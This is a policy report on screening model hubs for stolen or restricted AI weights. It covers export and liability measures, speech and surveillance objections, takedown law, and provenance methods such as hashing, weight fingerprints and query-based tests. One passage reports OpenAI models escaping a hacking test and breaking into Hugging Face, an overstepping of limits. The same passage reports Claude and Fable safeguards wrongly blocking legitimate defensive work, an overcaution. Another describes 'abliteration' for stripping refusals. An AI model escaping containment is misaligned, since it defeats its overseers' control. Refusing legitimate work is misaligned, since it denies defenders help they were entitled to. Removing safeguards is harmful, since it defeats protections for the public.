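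Lawyers doubt that the Bureau has the authority for all of this. The Bureau had earlier advised that remote use is not an export, which weakens the legal case for this rule as it did for the June letters. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had also backed a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed one. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. If the rule survives, the same legal theory might support later requiring overseas data centres to ask customers which models they run. When customers rent machines, though, their own answers would usually be the only evidence.

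### Making hosts liable for Chinese models

The White House has considered a measure much closer to the narrower proposal. On 20 July 2026 Axios reported that officials had discussed an executive order the year before. It would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed that the models were secure and accepted liability for a breach. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, which summarises the Axios report, the Commerce Department had also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation blocked these plans. The success of Kimi K3 and the departure of some of those officials revived the plans in July.

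Making hosts liable for breaches would give them a reason to find out what models they are running, so the government would not have to choose a fingerprinting method or set a threshold. But nobody can guarantee that a large model is secure, so many hosts would stop serving Chinese models, and the order would work much like a ban. To avoid liability, hosts would also have to recognise derivatives like Composer 2. The order would have covered models by country of origin, a much larger category than stolen or licensed weights.

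It would also have had to say who counts as a host. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen to power its customer-service agent, and DoorDash sends some tasks in an internal system to Kimi. If such a company runs the model on rented machines, the host could be the cloud provider, which cannot see the model, or the company renting the machines, which uses the model in its own product and would not think of itself as a platform. Placing the duty on whoever loads the weights would make more sense, but it would require thousands of ordinary businesses to screen models.

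The order does not seem to have gone any further. A piece in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, still described it as under consideration that summer. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, then reported that senior officials had considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After the industry protested, the officials backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

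By mid-November officials were discussing a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters wrote that the government had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action against Chinese AI companies". By the end of November, the government appears to have issued no order making hosts liable.

Existing restrictions, and those Congress is discussing, fall mainly on users. An order made public in October bars DeepSeek's models from the systems of federal civilian agencies. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that on 20 November the chairmen of the two House committees proposed extending the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. To comply, an agency or contractor would have to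 know which models its suppliers' products run on, and the committees say that tracing derivatives is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. Some companies are considering similar steps without a legal requirement; Cursor told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk".

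## The case against making platforms screen models

Opponents of a screening duty would keep platforms' responsibilities roughly as they are now. A hub or host would remove a model when someone with a good claim complained about it, and the government would pursue the thief or the licensee who broke the terms. Nobody has proposed a complete screening scheme, so few people have argued against one directly. The objections come from related disputes over Chinese models, terrorist videos and the export of software.

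### Open models, competition and defence

In July 2026, while the White House was discussing limits on Chinese models, Nvidia organised an open letter in defence of open weights. The signatories, who numbered more than 70 according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but asked policymakers not to prohibit them. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days after the letter came out, once their absence had become news, and that Anthropic did not sign.

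Part of the companies' argument is that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and repair weaknesses. They had an example that month, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked the work, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* adds that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model, which supporters of open weights pointed out all week.

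This is only one incident, and developers of closed models could give vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A company in the middle of a break-in may not have time to apply, though. Screening also would have covered the model that Hugging Face used only if the reference list included Chinese open models, not just stolen weights.

Days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thought the opposite "at least as likely". Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open ones.

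The other argument for open models is price. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, can offer a model whose weights are public. Competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing.

A screening duty could weaken that competition by costing small hosts proportionally more. By 2018 Google had spent over $100 million on Content ID, by its own account. Checking models against a list of twenty would cost far less, so the legal risk probably matters more than the cost of computing. A host that faced penalties for missing a derivative would be safest refusing any model it did not recognise. Amazon could hire people to investigate unfamiliar models, while a host with ten employees would probably offer only models from well-known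 developers.

Some people who value open models still want platforms to enforce restrictions on the dangerous ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but he would put open and closed models through the same safety reviews and ban any that failed. In reply to the common objection that bad actors would download banned models abroad, he says a US ban could reach both Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, which would make a banned model unattractive to ordinary businesses even if some copies survived elsewhere.

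### Inspecting everybody's uploads

Opponents also see a standing check on every upload as surveillance. People who publish a model have little reason to object when the hub inspects it. But a hub that wanted to stop unlicensed people from holding controlled weights would also have to check private projects, where companies keep unreleased work. The hub would need to store a fingerprint of every file so that it could search its collection again when the list of controlled models grew. Over time, it would build a record of who had built what from whose model. Some companies would rather not reveal this information, which would be very useful to a government or to a competitor that broke in.

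US constitutional law makes a compulsory search riskier than a voluntary one. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government and by anyone acting on its behalf. Courts have generally accepted evidence from PhotoDNA matches because companies look for abuse images on their own initiative. If Congress ordered hubs to search private projects, a defendant could argue that the hub had acted as a government agent and needed a warrant. If the court agreed, prosecutors might lose the evidence against a thief who had stored stolen weights on the hub.

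The argument might not succeed. US banks have to report suspicious transactions, and in 1974 the Supreme Court upheld earlier record-keeping and reporting rules. But even voluntary screening of private storage has proved unpopular. In 2021 Apple announced that it would compare photographs being uploaded to its cloud storage with hashes of known child sexual abuse images. Security researchers warned that governments would press the company to look for other material, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. EU law forbids governments to impose general monitoring duties on hosting services.

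### How the terrorist-content database grew

The researchers who criticised Apple feared that a list built for one purpose would come to serve others. The best-known example is the hash database of terrorist material. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced it in December 2016, and the following year they set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs it. When a member company finds a terrorist picture or video, it can add the hash to the database with a label describing the content. The other members compare the hash with their users' uploads.

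At first GIFCT's hash database covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list, mainly Islamic State, al-Qaeda and the Taliban. In March 2019 a gunman who belonged to no listed group broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Members added hashes of the recording and set up a procedure for sharing hashes after similar attacks. In July 2021 GIFCT announced that it would add attackers' manifestos, extremist publications and links to web pages. Reuters reported that the wider scope would include groups such as the Proud Boys, an American far-right organisation. The database grew from about 40,000 hashes at the end of 2017 to more than 200,000 in 2019, though much of that growth came from members sharing more material of the original kind.

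Critics mainly objected to the secrecy. In February 2019 a coalition of civil-liberties groups told the European Parliament that the public knew almost nothing about what the shared database contained. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, warned in 2020 that shared lists spread one company's mistakes to the others. A user whose video is removed can usually appeal to the platform, but may never learn that the database was involved and has no obvious way to contest the entry. Human-rights organisations also worried about losing evidence, because a video of an execution that a group filmed as propaganda may also help a war-crimes investigator prove what happened.

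GIFCT has replied that the database does not delete anything. Each member decides under its own rules what to do about a match, and members can dispute one another's labels. GIFCT publishes yearly reports that break the hashes down by category, and it commissioned an outside assessment of its effect on human rights. It also had a good reason for the 2021 expansion. The United Nations list had made the database lean heavily towards Islamist groups, which critics called biased, and adding far-right material helped to correct that.

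These replies answer some of the criticism, but an outsider still can't use yearly totals to check whether a particular video belongs on the list. The 2021 decision also suggests that a list can grow without anyone acting in bad faith, because people who see a serious harm just outside its limits will reasonably ask to include it.

A list of controlled models could grow in the same way. Officials might begin with stolen weights, which almost everyone would agree to block, and later add models made by distillation, then Chinese models they considered unsafe. The White House has already discussed measures against Chinese models as a group. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restriction currently poses a greater risk than open models do.

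Platforms have used lists of child-abuse images since 2009, and these lists still concern the sexual exploitation of children. Their scope has grown much less than that of lists of terrorist content, probably because the law defines abuse images fairly precisely, while governments have never agreed on a definition of terrorism. A statute limiting the list to weights stolen from their developer would therefore be harder to stretch than one covering models that "threaten national security".

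### Whether weights are speech

The digital-rights group EFF opposes export controls on AI models with the same First Amendment argument it made against encryption controls in the 1990s. The State Department treated encryption as a controlled export and refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish his encryption program, Snuffle, or his paper about it. Bernstein sued, and according to Lawfare, a district court held that both were speech under the First Amendment, which made the licence requirement an unconstitutional prior restraint (a ban imposed before publication). An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges settled the question.

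In an April 2024 Lawfare article, law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that weights differ from source code because programmers read and learn from source code, while weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, adds that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle is not a message from any human being, since everyone at the company might disagree with it. The article does not go so far as to say that weights have no First Amendment protection at all.

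In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published in October, Vagle (2026) considers the question open and asks what the government should do in the meantime. He sees export controls as the government's only realistic tool for now, and they would let officials restrict models with few checks. Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from ordinary judicial review, so a developer who objected might have little recourse except a constitutional claim.

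Vagle dislikes both possible outcomes of such a case. If the government won, it could restrict models almost at will. If it lost, it could not regulate the release of weights at all in the near term, and Congress might lose interest in writing a better law, according to a passage quoted in Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, a newsletter that rounds up Lawfare articles. He proposes that any licensing system include First Amendment protections from the start, whether or not weights turn out to be speech.

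The Supreme Court set out the usual form of such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it struck down a system that required a state board to approve films before cinemas could show them. It held that a censor must grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed time, bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected, and allow for a quick judicial decision. Later cases also require narrow and definite standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence simply because they dislike the applicant.

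A reference list that met these standards would be quite different from the June letters to Anthropic, which the Commerce Department sent privately and without a hearing. Officials would have to publish a definition of what could go on the list. If a hub held an upload because it matched the list, the uploader would have to learn why, and the government would have to justify the hold before a judge within a few days or weeks. The Center for American Progress says any law that lets the executive branch restrict a model should have similar safeguards, including mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

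The free-speech argument would not defeat every kind of screening. The First Amendment restrains the government, so Hugging Face could check uploads voluntarily without violating it. Courts would probably have little sympathy for someone who published weights they had stolen themselves. Even where code counts as speech, judges have let the government regulate what the code does. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech but still upheld an order that barred a website from posting it or linking to copies. The free-speech argument would be strongest against adding an open model to the list of controlled models after thousands of people had lawfully built on it.

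### How notice and takedown works

US copyright law is a detailed example of how a platform can remove material without looking for it first. Under section 512 of the Copyright Act, a company that hosts users' files is generally not liable for their infringements if it does not know about them and acts promptly when a copyright owner complains. This protection explicitly does not depend on monitoring.

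The owner, or someone acting for the owner, sends a signed notice that identifies the work and says where the infringing copy is. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and swear, under penalty of perjury, that they are entitled to act for the owner. The platform then removes the file and tells the uploader, who can reply with a counter-notice. In it, the uploader must state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and accept the authority of a federal court. Unless the owner sues, the platform puts the file back after 10 to 14 working days. Anyone who knowingly lies in a notice or counter-notice can be liable for the damage.

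Developers have already used copyright takedown notices for AI models. In March 2023 Meta sent GitHub a notice about a project that helped people download its leaked LLaMA weights, and GitHub took the project down. Nobody first had to establish whether copyright protects weights, and an uploader could still deny that there was any copyright to infringe. Trade-secret law fits stolen weights better but has no equivalent notice procedure, so a developer would have to persuade the hub or go to court.

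Hugging Face's content policy allows complaints on wider grounds, such as sexual content made without consent. A user can report a model on the site or by email, without owning any rights in it or making a sworn statement, and Hugging Face decides whether it breaks the rules. The uploader's reply is more like a negotiation than a legal defence. Gorwa and Veale describe staff and users arguing about GPT-4chan on the model's public discussion page, where the chief executive said it could stay if it carried more warnings and no longer had the tools that let people use it with one click. No US statute gives the uploader of a removed model a right to an explanation or sets a deadline for the decision.

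Congress recently expanded notice and takedown to require a small amount of searching. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, a platform must remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A similar rule for models would require a hub to remove the file named in a complaint and use its SHA-256 hash to look for identical copies. The hub would not have to check whether every upload resembles a model on a list.

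### What happened when people complained

Gorwa and Veale found in 2023 that hubs were improvising most of their moderation, with little legal guidance. By 2025 Hugging Face had a detailed policy, but its enforcement was patchy. Reporters at Transformer sent the company links to models designed to make sexual images of real celebrities. It removed some but left others up, including a video model of an actress with a description that referred to a film she had made at 15. It did not ban the people who had uploaded much of the material, and a brief further search found many more such models in their accounts. The company would not tell the reporters whether it looked for such models itself.

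A year later Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about apps on its site that make fake nude pictures. Her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) draws on research by Bouchaud and Semenzin of AI Forensics. Seven of the nine highly ranked image-editing apps they tested readily undressed a woman in a photograph when given a six-word prompt. They also put up their own apps, which they did not advertise for sexual use. Of the requests these apps received, 73% were sexual, and nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor.

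In the Joint Economic Committee letter, Hassan also questioned Hugging Face's reported claim that it has no technical way to check what people type into every app and what comes out, and asked whether it had ever tried. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show whether Hugging Face could compare files, which is much simpler than judging the pictures that hundreds of thousands of apps produce. The apps also run on Hugging Face's own site, so here the company is an inference host as well as a hub and can watch what they do.

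Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in November 2026 Hugging Face removed a model whose maker had marketed it for cyberattacks, but left many similar ones in place. In July the site held more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. One common method, "abliteration", alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 results for that word alone, though the two searches are too different to show growth. Stokel-Walker questions how Hugging Face applies its policy to these models, especially now that Nvidia, which organised the July letter, has bought the company.

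Complaints about ordinary crime have worked better. On 16 October 2026 the security company Aikido told Hugging Face about 42 pages on the site that imitated the login screens of well-known brands to steal passwords. All were offline by 29 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands*. But 23 had been up for more than a year before anybody complained, and Aikido recommended that platforms screen such pages when they are published.

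*免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), an article in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, reports that another security group, Malspark, scanned more than 3.27 million public projects on Hugging Face in late November and found five that would infect users' computers. Hugging Face removed all five after receiving a report. By then people had downloaded them 2,807 times, though some of those downloads probably came before the attackers made the projects malicious. The attackers had first published clean models to attract users and then changed the settings files on 26 November, so a single check at upload would have missed the change.

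Supporters of screening can fairly say that outsiders made nearly all the discoveries in these cases, sometimes after a year or more, and that Malspark's scan shows a whole hub can be searched. They can also point out that Hugging Face left the uploaders of deepfake models free to post more.

Opponents of mandatory screening can cite the same cases. Hugging Face removed the phishing pages and infected models within about two weeks of receiving their exact addresses. It left up deepfake and cyberattack models that people had already reported, so better file recognition would not have helped. Most models without safeguards are lawful, and some are useful to professional security testers. A reference list limited to controlled models would leave them out, and a broader list that included them would require Hugging Face to make thousands of difficult decisions of the kind it already handles badly.

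None of these cases involved a developer trying to recover stolen weights. Such a developer would have a strong motive to search the hubs and could report an exact copy with little more than its hash. But if the thief had fine-tuned and renamed the model, the developer would have to find it among millions and convince the hub that it descended from the stolen one. Notice and takedown therefore needs a reliable test of ancestry, as screening does, but the developer would have to run it instead of the platform.

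## Can a platform recognise a derivative?

A platform can test whether one model descends from another by comparing their files, the weights inside those files, or the models' answers to the same questions. Comparing files takes very little compute and is almost never wrong, but it finds only exact copies. Comparing weights has found nearly all ordinary fine-tunes in published tests, though most of those tests are small. Comparing answers doesn't require the files, but it makes more mistakes.

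### Exact copies

SHA-256 reads a file in blocks of 64 bytes and mixes each block into a running 256-bit value, which becomes the hash after the last block. If somebody changes the last bit of a single weight, the running value differs from that block onwards, and roughly half the bits of the final hash change. The altered model would give practically the same answers, but its hash would not show that it is related to the original. Different files practically never share a hash by accident, so matching hashes show that two files are identical.

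Hugging Face already has these hashes. According to its *Xet History & Overview*, the site keeps a small pointer for each large file, and the pointer contains the file's SHA-256 hash. To look for a stolen model across the whole site, the company would only have to search its records for one hash, or for several if the developer had split the model into multiple files.

Outsiders can do some of this too. SHA-Index, a volunteer registry, collects hashes from the pointers and treats the project with the earliest date as the original source. That rule makes sense for tracing re-uploads, but it would fail for stolen weights, because the thief may be the first person to publish them. In *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*, an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, Triskel Data Deterministic AI told another user that the site had no public way to look up a file by its hash. If that is still true,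 a developer who wants to search the site by hash has to rely on Hugging Face or on a registry like SHA-Index.

File hashes miss altered copies of a model, and they also miss unchanged weights saved in a different file format.

Hugging Face's newer storage system can recognise parts of files as well. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* explains that the system cuts each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and gives each chunk its own hash. An edit usually changes only the chunk that contains it, so the site doesn't need to store the others again. The system also checks some new chunks against everything already in storage, including other people's projects. The company built this to save space, but the same comparison could show that an upload consists largely of pieces of a listed model. It might catch a repackaged model, or one with only a few retrained layers. It would miss most full fine-tunes.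 A chunk holds about 32,000 weights at 16 bits each, and ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so few chunks would stay the same.

### Fingerprints of the weights

To recognise a fine-tune, a platform has to measure how close two sets of weights are. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA is a useful example because they published the code, the fingerprints and the tests.

The tool first reads the index at the beginning of the file, which lists the name, shape and position of every matrix of weights. Developers use different names for the same parts, so the tool translates them into standard ones. It then picks 524,288 weights from each large matrix, in 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights. The positions of the blocks look random, but they depend only on a fixed constant and the matrix's size, role and layer. The tool therefore picks the same positions in any two models of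 the same shape and can compare their weights one by one.

The tool reads little of each model because it samples only 524,288 weights from each large matrix. A typical model with seven billion weights has 32 layers, each with seven large matrices. At two bytes per weight, the samples from all 224 matrices come to about 235 megabytes, which is within the 100 to 300 megabytes that Bin Adil and Aamir report. For quantised files in the common GGUF format, the tool fetches the parts that contain the same positions and converts the values back to ordinary numbers.

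The tool then takes four measurements. It calculates the spread of the weights in each matrix, from the first layer to the last, and correlates the resulting curves for the two models. It compares some short lists of numbers that the models use to rescale signals between layers. It computes the cosine between the two sets of sampled weights, which was 0.9998 for the Llama 2 fine-tune. Finally, it compares the largest singular values of some matrices, which describe a matrix's overall structure more than its individual entries. The cosine is good at recognising light fine-tuning, but the spread curves and short lists are more reliable after heavy further training.

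A high similarity score can be misleading without scores from other models to compare it with. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between the spread curves of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, and the group's analysis was taken offline. People argued about the figure for days until they could compare it with the scores of unrelated models, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. By HonestAGI's own figures, models with a known common origin score above 0.9, so the result was suspicious but not far above that line. Unrelated models score well above zero partly because models with the same architecture tend to develop similar weight structures, as *Who Built This Model?* (2026) points out.

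The modelDNA tool turns its four measurements into a probability with a logistic formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃ + b₄s₄))

Here s₁ to s₄ are the average similarities, and the b's are constants that Bin Adil and Aamir fitted on synthetic examples. They required b₁ to b₄ to be non-negative, so greater similarity can never lower the probability. If the tool cannot compute a measurement, for instance because the matrices differ in shape, it uses the average for unrelated models instead. This probably biases the result towards "unrelated", although they describe it as neutral. That bias suits a tool they designed above all to avoid false accusations.

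If p is at least 0.90, the tool reports a match and labels the model as a likely copy, quantised copy, fine-tune or more distant descendant. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports only that the two models may belong to the same family. Matches with two different families suggest a merge. If two members of one family score within 0.03 of each other, the tool reports a tie. This can happen with a fine-tune of Mistral 7B because two versions of that model are closely related.

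Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 public models whose makers had documented the parent. They scored 13 of these against eight possible parents, which gave 13 true pairs. The 107 false pairs matched these models with parents from other families, or matched parents from different families with each other. The tool found the right parent every time and flagged none of the false pairs. True pairs scored at least 0.943, and false pairs scored at most 0.660.

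These results are excellent, but the test was small and the conditions were favourable. At 95% confidence, zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 2.8%, and 13 successes out of 13 with a recall as low as 79%. The true uncertainty is greater because the same few models appear in many of the pairs. The tool also mislabelled one fine-tune as a quantised copy and placed a merge in the right family without recognising it as a merge. It could not read one common type of 4-bit file well enough to reach a verdict, although it still ranked the right parent first.

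Other weight-based methods have had similar success in small tests. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) removed a component that interferes with the comparison and looked at what was left in each layer. The resulting score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised models from independent ones in benchmarks based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and on simpler networks. Among ten public models in the Llama 2 format, it correctly identified three as related to Llama 2 and seven as unrelated.

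Cisco has also released a tool, the Model Provenance Kit, which compares models' architecture, weights and tokenizer (the component that splits text into word fragments), according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the kit's weight scores to 37 of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Nvidia had built 22 of them from Alibaba's Qwen and six from Meta's Llama, and had trained the base weights of the other nine itself.

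Chang and colleagues looked at the 15 models most similar to each Nemotron model in a catalogue of 184. Qwen models made up 20.9% of these neighbours for the Qwen-based group, 11.9% for Nvidia's own group and none for the Llama-based group, compared with 12.0% of the whole catalogue. The groups rank in the expected order, but 20.9% of 15 is only about three neighbours, which is too weak a basis for a hub to hold an individual upload. The kit's direct comparison of two models may be stronger than this ranking. A reference list of Chinese models would also catch work published by an American company, as the Qwen-based Nemotron models show.

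### Recovering the recipe of a merge

The modelDNA tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. Since most merges are weighted sums of their parents, a merge's sampled weights are roughly the same mixture of its parents' sampled weights:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, where α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

Here y is the list of weights sampled from the merge, each x is the list from a possible parent, and each α is that parent's proportion. The tool uses least squares to choose the proportions, minimising the sum of the squared differences between the two sides, with the one constraint that the proportions add up to 1.

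The calculation would fail without the constraint. Parents that share a base have almost identical weights, so many different sets of proportions fit about equally well and small random differences decide the answer. With the constraint, the tool can take one candidate x₀, usually the shared base, and subtract it from everything:

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Subtracting the base model's weights can show which fine-tunes went into a merge. Suppose a base model has two weights, 1.000 and 2.000. Fine-tune A has 1.010 and 2.000, fine-tune B has 1.000 and 2.010, and a merge of them has 1.004 and 2.006. All four models look nearly the same. Subtracting the base leaves changes of 0.010 and 0 for A, 0 and 0.010 for B, and 0.004 and 0.006 for the merge, so the merge is 40% A and 60% B. Real fine-tunes have billions of weights, but separate training runs usually change them in nearly unrelated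 directions, so the same approach works.

Almost any mixture of such similar models fits closely, so a close fit does not prove that a model is a merge. The tool therefore measures how much of the best single parent's error the mixture removes. For an exact merge, the mixture removes nearly all of it. For a separate fine-tune of the same base, it can remove about 25% by chance, so the tool classifies a model as a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30%.

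Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on three merges with known ancestors, all from the Mistral family. For NeuralPipe-7B, the mixture removed 78% of the error, and the tool closely recovered the proportions, which the maker had varied from layer to layer. For Monarch-7B, the three-model merge, the tool recovered the proportions to within 0.011 but still labelled the result ambiguous, because the merging method had added noise and the mixture removed only 22% of the error.

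The third model, AlphaMonarch-7B, descends from Monarch-7B. When Monarch was among the candidates, the tool assigned Monarch a proportion of 1.000. In an earlier trial, where the candidates included grandparents but not Monarch, it assigned one grandparent 0.44. This is a problem for screening, because a hub that keeps fingerprints of only the controlled models will often lack the other parents of a merge. The hub might detect that a controlled model contributed, but it could not trust the proportion.

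### Comparing answers

A test that only queries a model can check a service whose weights nobody outside the company can see. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a fine-tuned model often continues a piece of text in the same way as its parent. They send the same random prompts to the suspect and to the possible parent, and compare the first token of each answer. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue in the same way. The agreement rate is

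μ = number of prompts with the same first token ÷ number of prompts

To find out whether this rate is unusually high, they also measure how often the suspect agrees with control models, which do similar work but are not its ancestors. For each control, a z-test then checks whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent more often than with the control. In its standard form,

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

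where μᵢ is the agreement rate with control i, m is the average of the two rates and T is the number of prompts. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 32% of prompts and with a control on 30%. With 1,000 prompts, z is about 0.97, and chance would produce a gap at least that large 17% of the time. With 3,000 prompts z is about 1.67 and the probability is 4.7%, just under the usual 5% limit.

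Any of the ten controls could give a misleading result by chance, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the ten probabilities and sets stricter limits for the smaller ones. The smallest must be at most 0.05 ÷ 10, the next at most 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The test classifies the suspect as a derivative only if all ten pass.

The test was run on two sets of popular Hugging Face models. The first had 100 derivatives of ten base models, with one to four billion weights each. The second had 383 derivatives and 57 base models, all with under a billion weights, and the derivatives' true parents were checked less carefully. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. When there was only one suspected parent to test, precision was close to 100%.

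Using more prompts increased recall but reduced precision. With 500 prompts, precision was 100% on the first set and 95% on the second, but recall was 81% and 56%. Larger samples normally reduce mistakes, but the 5% limit covers only mistakes caused by chance in the choice of prompts. Two medical models trained on similar texts may agree more often than the controls do, and more prompts make that similarity easier to detect. Good controls help. With four random controls, precision fell to 55% on the first set and below 10% on the more varied second set.

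*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) describes a method that compares models by their internal signals on 250 factual prompts, which requires access to the weights. Across 32 models, those trained separately on identical data had a higher average similarity (0.48) than fine-tunes of the same base (0.39). After a correction for differences in vocabulary, the averages were closer, at 0.35 and 0.33, but the separately trained models still scored higher.

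Nikolić and colleagues' test did better when Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Witness Overlap* on 176 models from 16 families. The test found 146 of 160 true derivatives (91% recall) and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. The unrelated pairs appear to match each derivative with the base models of the other 15 families, so they would not include close relatives. Li and colleagues identified each derivative's true parent from what its uploader had declared on Hugging Face.

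Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found that a model's answers to trivial questions can help identify it. He asked 165 models on OpenRouter for things like a random number, a colour or a coin flip, in four languages. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. He measured the difference between two models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over all 40 combinations of question and language. The divergence is 0 if the models give the same answers at the same rates and 1 if they never give the same answer.

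The study collected 326,047 answers for $34.44, or about 21 cents per model. It tested whether a service runs the model it advertises. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of the others (the equal error rate). The genuine comparisons used two halves of the same model's answers, which is an easy test. Accuracy fell when the two sets came from different hosts. In ten of 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model, the answers differed more than they did in the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Hosts may quantise a model differently or run different versions of it, so a mismatch does not prove dishonesty.

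The answers were less useful for tracing ancestry. Bruckner's method picked the right family for 59.5% of the models, compared with 18.4% by chance. It placed one of Nvidia's Nemotron models closer to Qwen than to any Llama model, even though Nvidia had built it from Llama. Chang and colleagues' weight comparison found no Qwen models near the Llama-based Nemotrons, which suggests that after heavy further training, a model's ancestry can still be detectable in its weights but not in its answers to short questions. Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples from the same model usually are to each other. He presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

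Someone who deliberately alters a model can weaken all these signals in its weights and answers. Most published accuracy figures come from models whose makers were probably not trying to hide anything.

### Which model came first

Most similarity scores are the same in both directions, so they can show that two models are related but not which came from the other. This matters if a developer builds a controlled model on a public one, as Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. If Composer 2 were on a reference list, Kimi K2.5 and other people's fine-tunes of it would match. A hub that treated every match as a derivative would flag Kimi K2.5 and its other lawful fine-tunes.

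Li and colleagues work out the direction with the help of a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. They treat each model's weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions. From one model, A, they draw one line to the other model, B, and one to the witness, W, and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

C(A; B, W) = (B − A) · (W − A) / (|B − A| |W − A|)

They then do the same from B. If A is the parent, the lines from A lead to two separate fine-tunes that have changed in nearly unrelated directions, so the cosine is close to 0. From a child, the parent and the other fine-tune lie in roughly the same direction, because reaching either one means undoing the child's own changes. If the two fine-tunes changed by equal amounts in unrelated directions, the cosine from the child is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Li and colleagues therefore take the model with the lower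 cosine as the parent. In their tests, the cosine averaged 0.02 from parents and 0.55 from children.

With one witness (another model from the same family), the method correctly identified which model was the parent in 95.3% of the parent–child pairs in the 16 families. It can fail when a fine-tune has changed much less than the witness, or when both have changed in similar ways. A hub may also not have a witness for stolen weights. Telling parent–child pairs from siblings, which are two fine-tunes of the same base, was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. A hub would often need to make this distinction, because a sibling of a controlled model may be lawful.

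People can also make false claims about a model's ancestry. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li et al., 2026) describes someone who claims credit for another person's model by presenting a close relative of it as its parent. A takedown system would have to guard against this, since a simple similarity score could support the false claim.

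### Models trained on another model's answers

A distilled model, or student, starts from its own weights, and training adjusts them until its answers resemble the teacher's. Comparing weights cannot reveal the link, because very different weights can produce similar answers and the two models may not even have the same shape. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, the weight score grouped distilled models with unrelated ones. They intended this because they were looking only for shared weights, but it means better weight comparison would not help a platform find distilled copies.

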